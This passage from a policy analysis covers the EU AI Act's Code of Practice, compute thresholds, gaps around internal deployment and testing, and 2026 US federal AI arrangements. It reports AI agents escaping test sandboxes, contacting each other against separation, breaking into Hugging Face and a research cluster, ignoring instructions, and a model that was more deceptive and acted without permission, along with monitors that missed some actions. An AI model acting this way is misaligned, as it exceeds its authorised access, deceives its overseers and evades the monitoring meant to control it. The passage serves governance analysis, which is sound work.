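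The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) states that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. The Commission could therefore in theory penalize a signatory that had followed every measure, though this would be awkward after it had called the Code adequate.

### Which models have systemic risk

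The Act's basic test is whether a model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Seoul commitments use nearly the same wording. Because this test alone would have led to the usual arguments about mixed benchmark results, the Act also presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if the provider used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it. The Commission can change this threshold as technology improves.

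Article 52 gives a provider two weeks to notify the Commission after a model meets this condition, or after the provider learns that it will. In the same notification, the provider can contest the presumption by arguing that the model's specific characteristics make it an exception that poses no systemic risk. If the Commission is not persuaded, the model remains covered. A one-sentence statement to a news site, like OpenAI's about GPT-4.1, would not be enough to exempt a model. The best candidate for an exception is probably a model that was trained with a great deal of compute but is far less capable than the leading models.

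A model below the threshold can also be covered. In *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), the European Commission explains that a model may pose systemic risk either because it is very capable or because it has a significant impact on the EU market for other reasons. The Commission can designate such a model on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. The Act's criteria include the model's size, training data, benchmark results, number of users and market impact, which the Act treats as high once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model. The Commission could therefore designate a cheap but popular model that is well behind the frontier. The provider can ask the Commission to reconsider, but not until six months after the designation.

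### Working out a model's training compute

A common rule of thumb for estimating training compute is:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are a model's weights, and tokens are the fragments of words it learns from. For each parameter, training on one token takes about two operations to produce a prediction and about four to work out how to correct it. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula counts only these active parameters.

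| Model | Calculation | Training compute | Presumed to have systemic risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
| 70 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | No |

The larger model passes the threshold after about 4.2 trillion tokens, well before its training ends. The smaller one would need about 24 trillion.

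Under Recital 111 of the Act, the total includes all computation intended to improve a model's capabilities before deployment, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The recital does not mention reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores, but this should also count because it has the same purpose.

These additions can push a model over the threshold. Suppose the 400-billion-parameter model generated 5 trillion of the 15 trillion tokens used to train the smaller one. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token, so the synthetic data would take 2 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (5 × 10¹²) = 4 × 10²⁴ operations. That would raise the smaller model's total to 1.03 × 10²⁵, just above the threshold. Reinforcement learning alone could have the same effect. It takes about eight operations per parameter per token, because the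 model has to generate answers before training on them, so the smaller model would pass the threshold after about 6.6 trillion tokens of reinforcement learning.

A developer therefore cannot stay below 10²⁵ by moving work from the main training run to later stages. But compute that customers use to run the finished model does not count, even if it greatly improves the model's answers.

### The one-third rule for modified models

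Many companies adapt models that others have built, and the Act would be unworkable if each became responsible for the whole model. The Commission addressed this in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). A company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, and its duties then cover only the modification (*Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, artificialintelligenceact.eu).

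For the 400-billion-parameter model, a third of the original compute is 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, enough to train the whole model on another 5 trillion tokens. A company adapting the model for customer service or legal research would use a tiny fraction of that.

Companies that modify a model often don't know how much compute the original developer used. In that case they can use a third of the legal threshold instead, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for a model with systemic risk. In this example they would reach that figure after only 1.4 trillion tokens, so a company can become a provider sooner when the original developer doesn't disclose its compute.

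The rules are less clear below one-third. The Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", specifically when they exceed the threshold. But *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) describes a case-by-case test of whether the model has changed significantly, with one-third as a presumption. A company that uses very little compute to strip the safeguards from a downloadable model would not count as a provider under the FAQ's wording, but might under a case-by-case test. The Code partly addresses this by requiring the original developer to choose safeguards that can withstand such tampering, taking into account how it releases the model.

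The one-third rule does not apply to a developer's changes to its own model. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), these changes are always part of the same model's lifecycle. A developer therefore cannot avoid its duties by giving an updated model a new name.

### Before release and after an update

The Safety and Security chapter has the kind of timetable that the Seoul commitments lacked.

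| Deadline | What a signatory must do |
|---|---|
| No later than four weeks after notifying the Commission, and two weeks before release | Approve its safety framework |
| Before release | Complete a full assessment of systemic risks and decide that they are acceptable |
| By release | Give the Commission's AI Office a Model Report on the risks, tests and safeguards |
| Before releasing a deliberate change that materially undermines its safety case | Repeat the full assessment and update the report |
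| At least every six months, for its most capable models on the market | Update the report, with some exceptions |

The AI Office may let a company acting in good faith deliver the Model Report up to 15 business days late, but the company must provide an interim report explaining why it considers the risks acceptable.

These rules would have settled much of the argument over Gemini 2.5 Pro. Under the Act, a model is on the market once a company supplies it commercially in the EU, whether or not users pay, so calling a release experimental makes no difference. Google published the first model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro 16 business days after release, one day more than the Code allows. Its policy of publishing a full report once per model family would also have been hard to maintain, because one Model Report can cover several models only if the assessment of one can't be understood without reference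 to the others.

But the public might not have learned any more. The Model Report goes to the AI Office, and companies have to publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. The chapter sets no deadline for that summary.

The duties are lighter for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model whose risks the company has already shown to be acceptable. Among other conditions, the newer model must score no higher than the reference on relevant benchmarks, apart from small gains that do not materially increase the risk. Its developer need not publish a summary, give outside evaluators free access after release or update its Model Report every six months. This is a sensible way to treat a small, cheap version of a well-tested model. The company applies the test itself but must justify the result in the Model Report, so the AI Office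 can see its reasoning. OpenAI never had to supply such reasoning for GPT-4.1.

The exemption from the security measures is more questionable. A company need not protect a model that is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download, on the reasoning that a thief would gain nothing by stealing it. But "less capable" is as open to dispute as the White House's "overall more powerful", and the exemption covers more models every time someone publishes a stronger open model. The chapter does say that its terms should be interpreted in light of their purpose, which should rule out exempting a model that is weaker overall than the open model but better at designing a pathogen.

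The Code is stricter about competition than the companies' own frameworks. Signatories may continue to develop, release or use a model only if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable, and this measure makes no exception for what competitors do. Each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, but these must include a safety margin and, for the main risks, use measurable levels of capability.

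### Who signed and who refused

Companies can sign the whole Code or individual chapters. The Commission's list of September 2026 names 21 companies that signed all three chapters, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. This is fewer than the 26 early signatories that Euronews reported in *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). The safety chapter matters only to companies with the most advanced models, and many companies on the Commission's list, such as the Italian telecoms company Fastweb, are far from having one.

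xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. It said it supported AI safety, but considered the Code's transparency and copyright rules harmful, according to Outlook Business (2025). This choice of chapters does not reduce xAI's legal duties. It still has to comply with the Act on transparency and copyright, and to show the Commission how it does so.

Meta refused to sign any of it. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. The objection about going beyond the Act has some basis, because the Code spells out deadlines and procedures that the Act does not contain. The objection about legal uncertainty is weaker, because a company outside the Code has to work out for itself what will satisfy the Commission. Meta had signed both the White House and Seoul commitments, which no regulator could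 enforce. Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek are also missing from the Commission's list of signatories.

### What changed on 2 August 2026

The duties for new general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). Models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply.

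Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, obtain access to models, require companies to reduce risks and impose fines. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The 3% maximum applies to companies with a turnover above €500 million. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes draft rules that would give the Commission five years to impose a fine. Certain investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years.

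The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, later said that about ten developers of the most advanced models had received safety questions and about twenty companies had received copyright questions. In TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, she confirmed that the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese companies.

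On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about incidents in which their models had escaped test environments and attacked other organisations. Virkkunen told reporters that the companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Uuk (2026) writes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

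The companies' replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson for the Commission said only that it was assessing the replies.

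The Commission will have trouble checking some of what companies tell it. Uuk describes an open letter in which three civil society groups point out that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They ask the EU to develop the ability to verify providers' claims, including those about compute.

OpenAI and Anthropic could argue in the planned proceedings that their incidents fall outside the Act, which exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. This defence would be weak for any model that customers could already use. It would be stronger for an unreleased model, but Article 55 requires providers to deal with systemic risks from a model's development as well as its use, which would make little sense if the Act exempted everything before release. By signing the Safety and Security chapter, both companies also agreed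 to assess risks throughout a model's life, including before release.

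## Internal use and testing: the deployments that most commitments left out

Companies and governments tied most of their first promises to public release, so OpenAI and Anthropic can argue that those promises don't cover an incident that happened before release. For an unreleased model, the White House signatories promised only to protect the weights. *OpenAI's Approach to Frontier Risk*, from October 2023, named the image generator DALL-E 3 as the company's first major public release covered by the White House commitments. It also described a safety board, shared with Microsoft, that had to approve either company's deployment of a model above a certain capability. The board focused on deployment, not on earlier decisions such as whether to train a model of a given size.

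Some company policies also applied while a model was still being developed. Anthropic's original policy could require an evaluation in the middle of a training run, and OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development, but only at the Critical threshold.

It was reasonable for commitments to start at release. People outside the company could begin to misuse a model once they had access to it, and a chatbot they couldn't reach seemed unlikely to hurt them. Outsiders could also see when a model was released. PauseAI could count the days from the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro until Google published a report on it, but couldn't have done the same for an internal deployment it didn't know about.

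### The case for covering internal use, and the objections

An unreleased model can now harm people who have never heard of it. In Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler compares such a model to a new aeroplane that crashes onto people on the ground during a test flight.

Researchers often test versions of a model without its usual safeguards, and a dishonest employee or an intruder could use one for a cyberattack. The model itself could also cause harm. AI systems increasingly write the code that companies use to build and monitor later systems. Anthropic said in June 2026 that Claude wrote over 80% of the company's internal code. As Transformer explains, a misaligned model could hide inconvenient results or steer researchers towards dead ends, and they would struggle to notice because they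 don't know in advance what the right result is. A test just before the next model's release would be too late to prevent this damage.

One objection to reporting on unreleased models is that competitors would learn what is coming. An early version of California's SB 53 would have made companies' reports on internal risks public. Companies fiercely opposed this, and legislators dropped the requirement. The largest developers now file the reports privately with a state office, where a single adviser reviews them. The law sets no minimum standard for their contents.

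OpenAI's conduct weakens this objection. In May 2026 it announced that an unreleased model had disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture. According to Transformer, the same model had ignored an instruction to keep some test results private and posted them on a public website. OpenAI took at least ten weeks to disclose this. It could not have delayed to keep the model's existence secret, because it had already publicised the model's success.

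A better objection is that monitoring takes extra computing power. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the activity it monitors, so a test that needs 1,000 hours of chip time would need about 200 more. If a company does this monitoring and its rivals do not, it falls behind them.

It is also hard to say when a model in training counts as in use. In reinforcement learning, a model may run programs and use tools thousands of times before any employee gives it real work. It may also generate data for other models or grade their answers. A scope clause can avoid this problem by basing coverage on what a model can access, whether or not anyone is "using" it. For example, OpenAI's monitoring rule of August 2026 depends on whether a model uses tools.

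### What went wrong in 2026

| Event | Stage | When the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's long-running model posted results publicly, against instructions | Internal evaluation of an unreleased model | 20 July |
| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July | Internal evaluation of a research model not meant for release, and of GPT-5.6 Sol with reduced safeguards | Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI its own role on 21 July |
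| Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems in three incidents, the earliest in April | Evaluation in an outside company's test environment, without cyber safeguards | 30 July |
| Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet | Test by AISI, without cyber safeguards | 4 August |
| An OpenAI research model got past network restrictions on 20 September | Training | Within about a week |

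The long-running model best fit the description of internal deployment. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a limited group inside the company was using the model under monitoring when it began to behave in ways that earlier tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, and added a monitor that follows a whole session instead of judging each action separately. It then restored limited access. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the monitor still missed a few misaligned actions, all of which the company judged to be low in severity.

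The text of the Preparedness Framework covered this stage because it includes significant agents that only OpenAI's staff use. But the safeguards against misalignment in its disputed row on cybersecurity are for "large-scale" internal deployment, and OpenAI described this use as limited. The pause therefore seems to have been OpenAI's own choice. The episode also supports the company's argument that no set of tests can predict everything and that some failures appear only once people use a model. That is a good reason to permit limited internal use if someone is monitoring it and can stop it.

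Nobody was monitoring the agents closely enough in the Hugging Face case. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the problem to training runs in May and June. On 12 May an agent left a message for others, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and on 26 May an agent gained unintended access to the internet. An internal team noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July did not grasp its significance. OpenAI fixed the immediate faults and resumed its cybersecurity evaluations. Agents looking for answers to those evaluations then broke into Hugging Face's systems and, over the following week, into one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI discovered the activity through an alert on 19 July.

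OpenAI was running these evaluations to decide which safeguards the models would need on release, so it had deliberately left many safeguards off. Frontier safety frameworks depend on such tests, so keeping a promise about release can create a danger before release. OpenAI later found that the instructions and software it supplies with its public product could reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure in this evaluation more than a hundredfold. It also said that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. OpenAI knew about the incident when it improved those monitors, so the second estimate may overstate how well they would detect a new one.

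It is doubtful whether any commitment covered the main model. The White House text required OpenAI to protect the model's weights but not to contain its behaviour. The Preparedness Framework covers frontier models that OpenAI plans to deploy externally, and OpenAI never meant to release this one. The clause on internal agents might apply, but OpenAI could argue that an evaluation is not a deployment. In November OpenAI defined internal deployment as employees using a model for practical work, and placed testing in a separate research stage. Under that definition, the safeguards for large-scale internal deployment did not apply to the July evaluation, however many agents took part. The Seoul commitment to assess risks throughout a model's life does cover testing, but it lets the company decide what is appropriate.

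Mackenzie Arnold, quoted in Transformer, said the breach apparently did not count as a reportable incident under the safety laws of California, New York or Illinois. OpenAI commissioned an outside review from METR and Redwood Research but asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune (2026). That period excludes the warning signs in May and the attack on OpenAI's own cluster after 13 July.

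Anthropic's incidents fell into a different gap. Its policy already covered some internal models, and SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reported that the company's August Risk Report described an unreleased model more capable than Mythos 5. But a duty to describe a model's risks doesn't specify how an outside tester should contain the model. Giving a model to an outside tester is external deployment in the ordinary sense, because people outside the company can use it. It is not a public release, so the White House promises on testing and reporting did not apply.

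Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company's security work had overlooked evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of the records afterwards. In a letter to the company, the office of US Representative Casar notes that the earliest incident went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and Casar's office argues that nothing suggests Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught the problem.

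A mistake in the test environment had left the internet accessible, so these models did not have to break out. They continued even after encountering evidence that the systems were real. Anthropic thinks they may have explained that evidence away, partly because their instructions said they had no internet access. In a later assessment, Anthropic conceded that its pre-release auditing had not revealed misalignment this severe.

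### The pauses of summer and autumn

Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. On 26 August its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of its pre-release models and briefly paused its own cyber evaluations. It suspended its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, and some were still waiting for manual review at the end of August.

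Few of these pauses followed from a written promise. OpenAI imposed its first restrictions before it judged that Astra might be Critical, so its promise to halt development of such a model did not yet apply. Anthropic's promises to delay applied to situations involving highly capable models and competitors, not faulty test environments. Both acted sensibly, but outsiders had no agreed conditions for judging whether the companies resumed too soon.

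OpenAI paused again after the incident of 20 September, suspending training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report from the Chinese technology site IT之家. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI later cited the pause as a choice it had made despite the competitive disadvantage, without knowing whether other developers applied comparable standards. Anthropic said its own six-week delay, announced in November, was unrelated to any safety incident.

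In late September, OpenAI made a separate decision to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra. The model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes went ahead without asking the user's permission, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted at length in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. OpenAI tested a model it meant to sell and held it back because of the results, which is the kind of decision release-based commitments are designed for. A check before release could not have stopped the research model that attacked Hugging Face, because OpenAI never intended to release that model.

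### New promises about testing and training

Anthropic's August 2026 changes mainly concern evaluations. The company built a system that blocks a model's attempts to probe or escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. It also extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal use of frontier agents.

Anthropic then asked every organisation that tests its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices. By default, testers should cut off internet access and check that it is off before each evaluation. They should state in the instructions what the model may and may not touch, and monitor the test as it runs. They should also confirm that the task can be solved, because a model given an impossible task is more likely to look for a way around the rules. These requests extend a developer's safety promises to the organisations that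 test its models, which earlier commitments had hardly covered. But Anthropic announced them in a post, not as an amendment to its Responsible Scaling Policy, so it is unclear whether the policy's rules on board approval and published revisions apply to them.

On 28 September, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation "before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". Ideally, this would amount to a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI would require the argument much earlier, during training. The word "continuing" is useful because an argument that was sound at the start of a run may fail as the model becomes more capable.

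Under the proposal, several senior managers would review each safety case, and any of them could veto the run. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* lists the head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist among the reviewers. The managers responsible for a run would answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledged a serious alert in time, the run would pause automatically. The developer would also need to be able to trace where it had used a misaligned model's output, for instance to train or grade another model.

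These are substantial requirements, but the reviewers on that list all work for the developer, and some would presumably want the run to go ahead. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admitted they would be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. thezvi thought the proposal would be a very large improvement if OpenAI fully implemented it, but was not sure it would be enough.

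The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment. Read literally, they would have applied to the May and June training runs in which the warning signs appeared, but not to the July evaluation in which the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's August monitoring rule does cover such evaluations, so the two measures together leave less uncovered than either would alone.

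By 18 November OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases, and that a model must pass a safety review before moving from research to internal deployment and another before external deployment. It now monitors all internal deployments in which models use tools, and considers it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access. OpenAI wrote that these determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, which leaves open whether the group has to see every one.

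## Two US federal arrangements of 2026: a secret definition and a missing one

OpenAI and Anthropic wrote their own new rules on testing and training, and mostly apply them through their own managers. In 2026 the Trump administration made two voluntary arrangements that give people outside the companies a role. Under Executive Order 14409, of 2 June, the National Security Agency (NSA) judges which models are unusually capable of hacking, and developers can give the government early access to them. Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, of 29 September, six companies promised to work with outside auditors. The public can't tell which models either arrangement covers, because the order relies on a classified test and the Accord doesn't define "frontier models".

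### What the June order provides

The order gave several agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to build the classified test and design a voluntary framework based on it. Under the framework, developers can ask whether a model still under development is covered, give the government early access to it, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who receive it next.

The test covers only cyber abilities. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but had only mediocre hacking ability would stay below the threshold. The rest of the order helps explain this narrow focus. It directs agencies to better protect government computers and sets up a clearinghouse for government and industry to coordinate fixes for software flaws. It also directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate.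 The administration evidently wants to identify these models both because they are dangerous and because defenders could use them.

The NSA's director makes the final decision on the threshold. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) pointed out that this puts an intelligence agency in charge rather than a civilian body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The agencies must consult the Commerce Department, which includes NIST, when they design the scheme, but the order does not list Commerce among those the director consults about the threshold. The wording in the Federal Register is also less clear than most summaries of it. The director determines "the threshold at which an AI model should be designated", but the order does not explicitly assign anyone to apply that threshold to a particular model. Tech Policy Press interprets the order as giving the director that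 job too, which is the natural reading because the order names nobody else.

The early access period lasts up to 30 days and ends when the developer plans to release the model to other trusted partners, not when the public gets it. If a company planned to give a new model to selected banks and software firms on 1 October and to everyone on 1 November, the government could have it from 1 September, two months before the public. But the order sets no minimum, so a single day of access would also fit the wording. Fortune (2026) suggested that a longer period might have seemed too burdensome for such a competitive industry.

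The order doesn't require a developer to wait if the government finds something alarming on the 29th day. It also does little about models that a company never plans to release, because they have no release date to count back from. The research model that took part in the July attack on Hugging Face was one of these.

The order's provision on frontier models does not authorize officials to create a licensing, preclearance or permit requirement for developing or releasing AI models. An agency therefore cannot cite the provision as its authority for a licensing scheme. Many people describe the order as ruling out mandatory licensing, but this is imprecise because the provision does not take away powers that the government has under other laws.

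### The CAISI agreements and the August framework

Some developers were already giving the government early access. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, has testing agreements with five companies. The administration announced voluntary agreements between CAISI and several leading developers on 5 May, four weeks before the order. The consultancy EY says the order formalizes the opportunity for this kind of review.

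The two schemes overlap, but CAISI's agreements are with particular companies, while the order's framework applies to particular models. A company knows whether it has an agreement, but it may have to ask the government whether its model qualifies for the framework. CAISI is part of NIST, whereas the order gives the NSA the decision about coverage. The order does not mention CAISI or specify whether a model that CAISI has tested needs a second review. A company with an agreement could reasonably wonder whether giving CAISI access is enough, particularly if CAISI and the NSA apply different tests.

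By August the administration had a framework, but it did not publish the text. The public knows its scope only from unnamed sources, who said it covers closed models (those whose weights the developer keeps private) that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose a risk to national security. They said it excludes open models. Without the text, outsiders cannot confirm this account or tell how the conditions combine.

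If the account is accurate and a model has to meet all the conditions, the framework covers less than the order seemed to. A fixed threshold of cyber ability would cover every model that reached it, but if a model must also be state-of-the-art, some would lose coverage as rivals improved, even though they would still be just as useful to a hacker. The framework might be broader than the order in another respect, because "national security" could include biological weapons as well as cyberattacks.

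The exclusion of open models is the hardest part to defend on safety grounds. Developers cannot recall a model after publishing its weights, so examining it in the month before publication would be especially useful. There are practical arguments for the exclusion, however. Giving chosen partners early access makes little sense when everyone is about to receive the model, and foreign developers would be unlikely to hand their open models to the NSA. Open models have also generally been less capable than the best closed ones, so a state-of-the-art requirement might exclude most of them anyway. But then the separate exclusion would matter only for open models that had caught up with the best closed ones, and those are the open models the government would have most reason to examine.

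### What a secret threshold does

A developer can't plan around a secret test the way it can plan around the EU's compute threshold, so it has to build the model and then ask whether it is covered. The order lets the government share its assessments with developers "as appropriate", so developers might not learn the result, as Breaking Defense (2026) noted. The NSA could also change the threshold without telling anyone, whereas Anthropic has to publish each change to its policy.

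A developer that disagrees with the NSA has no clear way to object. The June order has no equivalent of the EU procedure for contesting coverage, and it states that it creates no rights enforceable against the government in court.

Secrecy also leaves companies ignorant about each other. Suppose two developers have similar models, and the first delays its release by 30 days so that the government can examine it. If the second releases immediately, the first cannot tell whether its rival refused to cooperate, received a quick answer, or has a model just below the threshold. This matters because some of Anthropic's and OpenAI's promises depend on what rivals do. For example, an official finding that a competitor's model was dangerous would be good evidence for applying OpenAI's competitor clause, but OpenAI cannot use a classified finding that it cannot see.

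Outside checkers are even worse off, because when a company releases a model without mentioning the government, they cannot tell whether the model was never covered or its developer declined to take part. The result resembles the null compliance in New York, except that an official decides which models are covered. That removes the company's temptation to interpret the rule in its own favour, but it gives the public no more information.

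The order does not explain why the test is classified, but there are good reasons it might be. A realistic test of hacking ability may use unpatched software flaws, or techniques that resemble the NSA's. Publishing it would help attackers and could show foreign governments what American agencies find difficult. A developer that knew the questions could also train a model to fail them and so avoid designation.

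These reasons justify keeping the test questions secret, but not necessarily the threshold. OpenAI has published a general description of High cyber capability without releasing everything it uses to test for it, and the NSA could do the same. The NSA could also name each covered model once the developer had released it, so that journalists and rival companies would know whom to question. This would reveal nothing about the test. The order does not prevent either step, since it classifies the benchmarking process but leaves open how much officials may disclose about the threshold.

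### Whether the order is voluntary in practice

Christopher Koopman, chief executive of the Abundance Institute, objected on X that "Being labeled a 'covered frontier model' isn't voluntary at all". Breaking Defense reported his objection and agreed that developers cannot opt out of the NSA's assessment. Ropes & Gray similarly calls the order a voluntary framework with mandatory implications in the title of its commentary.

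Koopman is right about the label, but the objection needs some qualification. The NSA can test a model without the developer's help if the model is on sale or anyone can download its weights. To test an unreleased model, it normally needs the developer to provide access, and the order does not compel the developer to do so. The label itself also imposes no duties, so a developer whose model the NSA designates may still refuse early access and release the model when it likes.

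The more convincing argument is that the government has other ways to act against a company that refuses. In June 2026, the month of the order, the government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. Export controls restrict who may receive a product abroad and, unlike the framework, are compulsory. The order's language about licensing did not prevent them, because it limits only what the order's own provision on frontier models authorizes. The agencies had until August to finish the classified test, so the controls probably did not depend on a designation under it. Developers could see from the controls that the government could restrict a model without the developer's consent, and a company deciding whether to share its next model with the NSA would presumably take that into account.

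OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 is weaker evidence. The order's system of trusted partners encourages companies to give a model to a small group first, but companies also do this for their own reasons, such as finding faults or preventing misuse. The release alone cannot show whether OpenAI was responding to pressure. Still, the order gives officials some influence over this stage, because they can help select the partners. A company that wants a particular customer to have early access therefore has a commercial reason to stay on good terms with those officials.

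The administration says it is cooperating with the industry and does not want to regulate it. The order opens with a promise not to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation". Trump was due to sign an earlier draft on 21 May, with technology executives present, but cancelled the event because he disliked the text. He told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead", Fortune reported. According to EY, White House officials and companies had worried about the draft's effect on innovation. Trump signed the revised version without a ceremony.

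This history supports the administration's claim that it did not intend to create a licensing system by another name, since an administration that wanted one would be unlikely to have withdrawn a draft because it might slow companies down. But a company's freedom to refuse depends on what it expects to happen afterwards, and the June export controls gave companies reason to be cautious. The order does not promise that the government won't hold a refusal against a developer in decisions about exports or contracts. Such a promise would make the scheme more clearly voluntary.

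### The Accord and its four layers

In September the administration turned to the companies' internal controls. In *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring described this approach, which Trump called "self-policing", as light regulation and a move in the opposite direction from June, when the president had ordered a scheme for the government to examine models. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

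Trump and six executives signed the one-page Accord: Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. All of their companies except xAI had also signed the White House commitments of 2023. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists several people who attended the White House meeting but did not sign, including Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos.

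Zuckerberg wrote afterwards that the leaders of "every major American lab" had committed to the controls. That is true only if Microsoft and Amazon do not count as major labs. Both build models, and the Biden administration had included them in its first group of leading companies.

The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the accord's text. The accord's main promises are four "layers of controls and audits".

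| Layer | What each company promises | What the text leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | To monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensure that they do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways | Which abilities are too dangerous, and what the company does if a model has them |
| Internal team | To check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems | Whether the team is separate from the people who build the models |
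| Outside auditor or evaluator | To have someone independent assess whether the controls operate as intended | Who qualifies, and what they may see |
| Board committee | To oversee the work, receive the reports and ensure that the company fixes any problems | What makes a committee independent, and how often it meets |

The companies also promised to meet regularly to agree on standards and accepted that it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law as the technology evolves.

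The Accord clearly improves on the 2023 commitments in one respect, by covering training as well as deployment. The earlier commitments promised tests and reports mainly for public releases. The Accord's promise about hacking is an obvious response to the test incidents earlier in the year. Read strictly, though, "training and deployment" could leave out evaluations like the one that led to the Hugging Face attack, especially under OpenAI's later definition of deployment. That would be a perverse reading of a promise to stop models from hacking, but the drafters could have ruled it out by adding the word "testing".

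The Accord is weaker in other ways. None of its four layers requires a company to publish anything. Auditors and internal teams report to the board committee, which does not have to report to the public or the government. A company could therefore lawfully keep an unfavourable audit secret and still truthfully claim to have followed the Accord. The layers also omit any specific promise to protect model weights from theft, which the companies had made in 2023.

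### A frontier model without a definition

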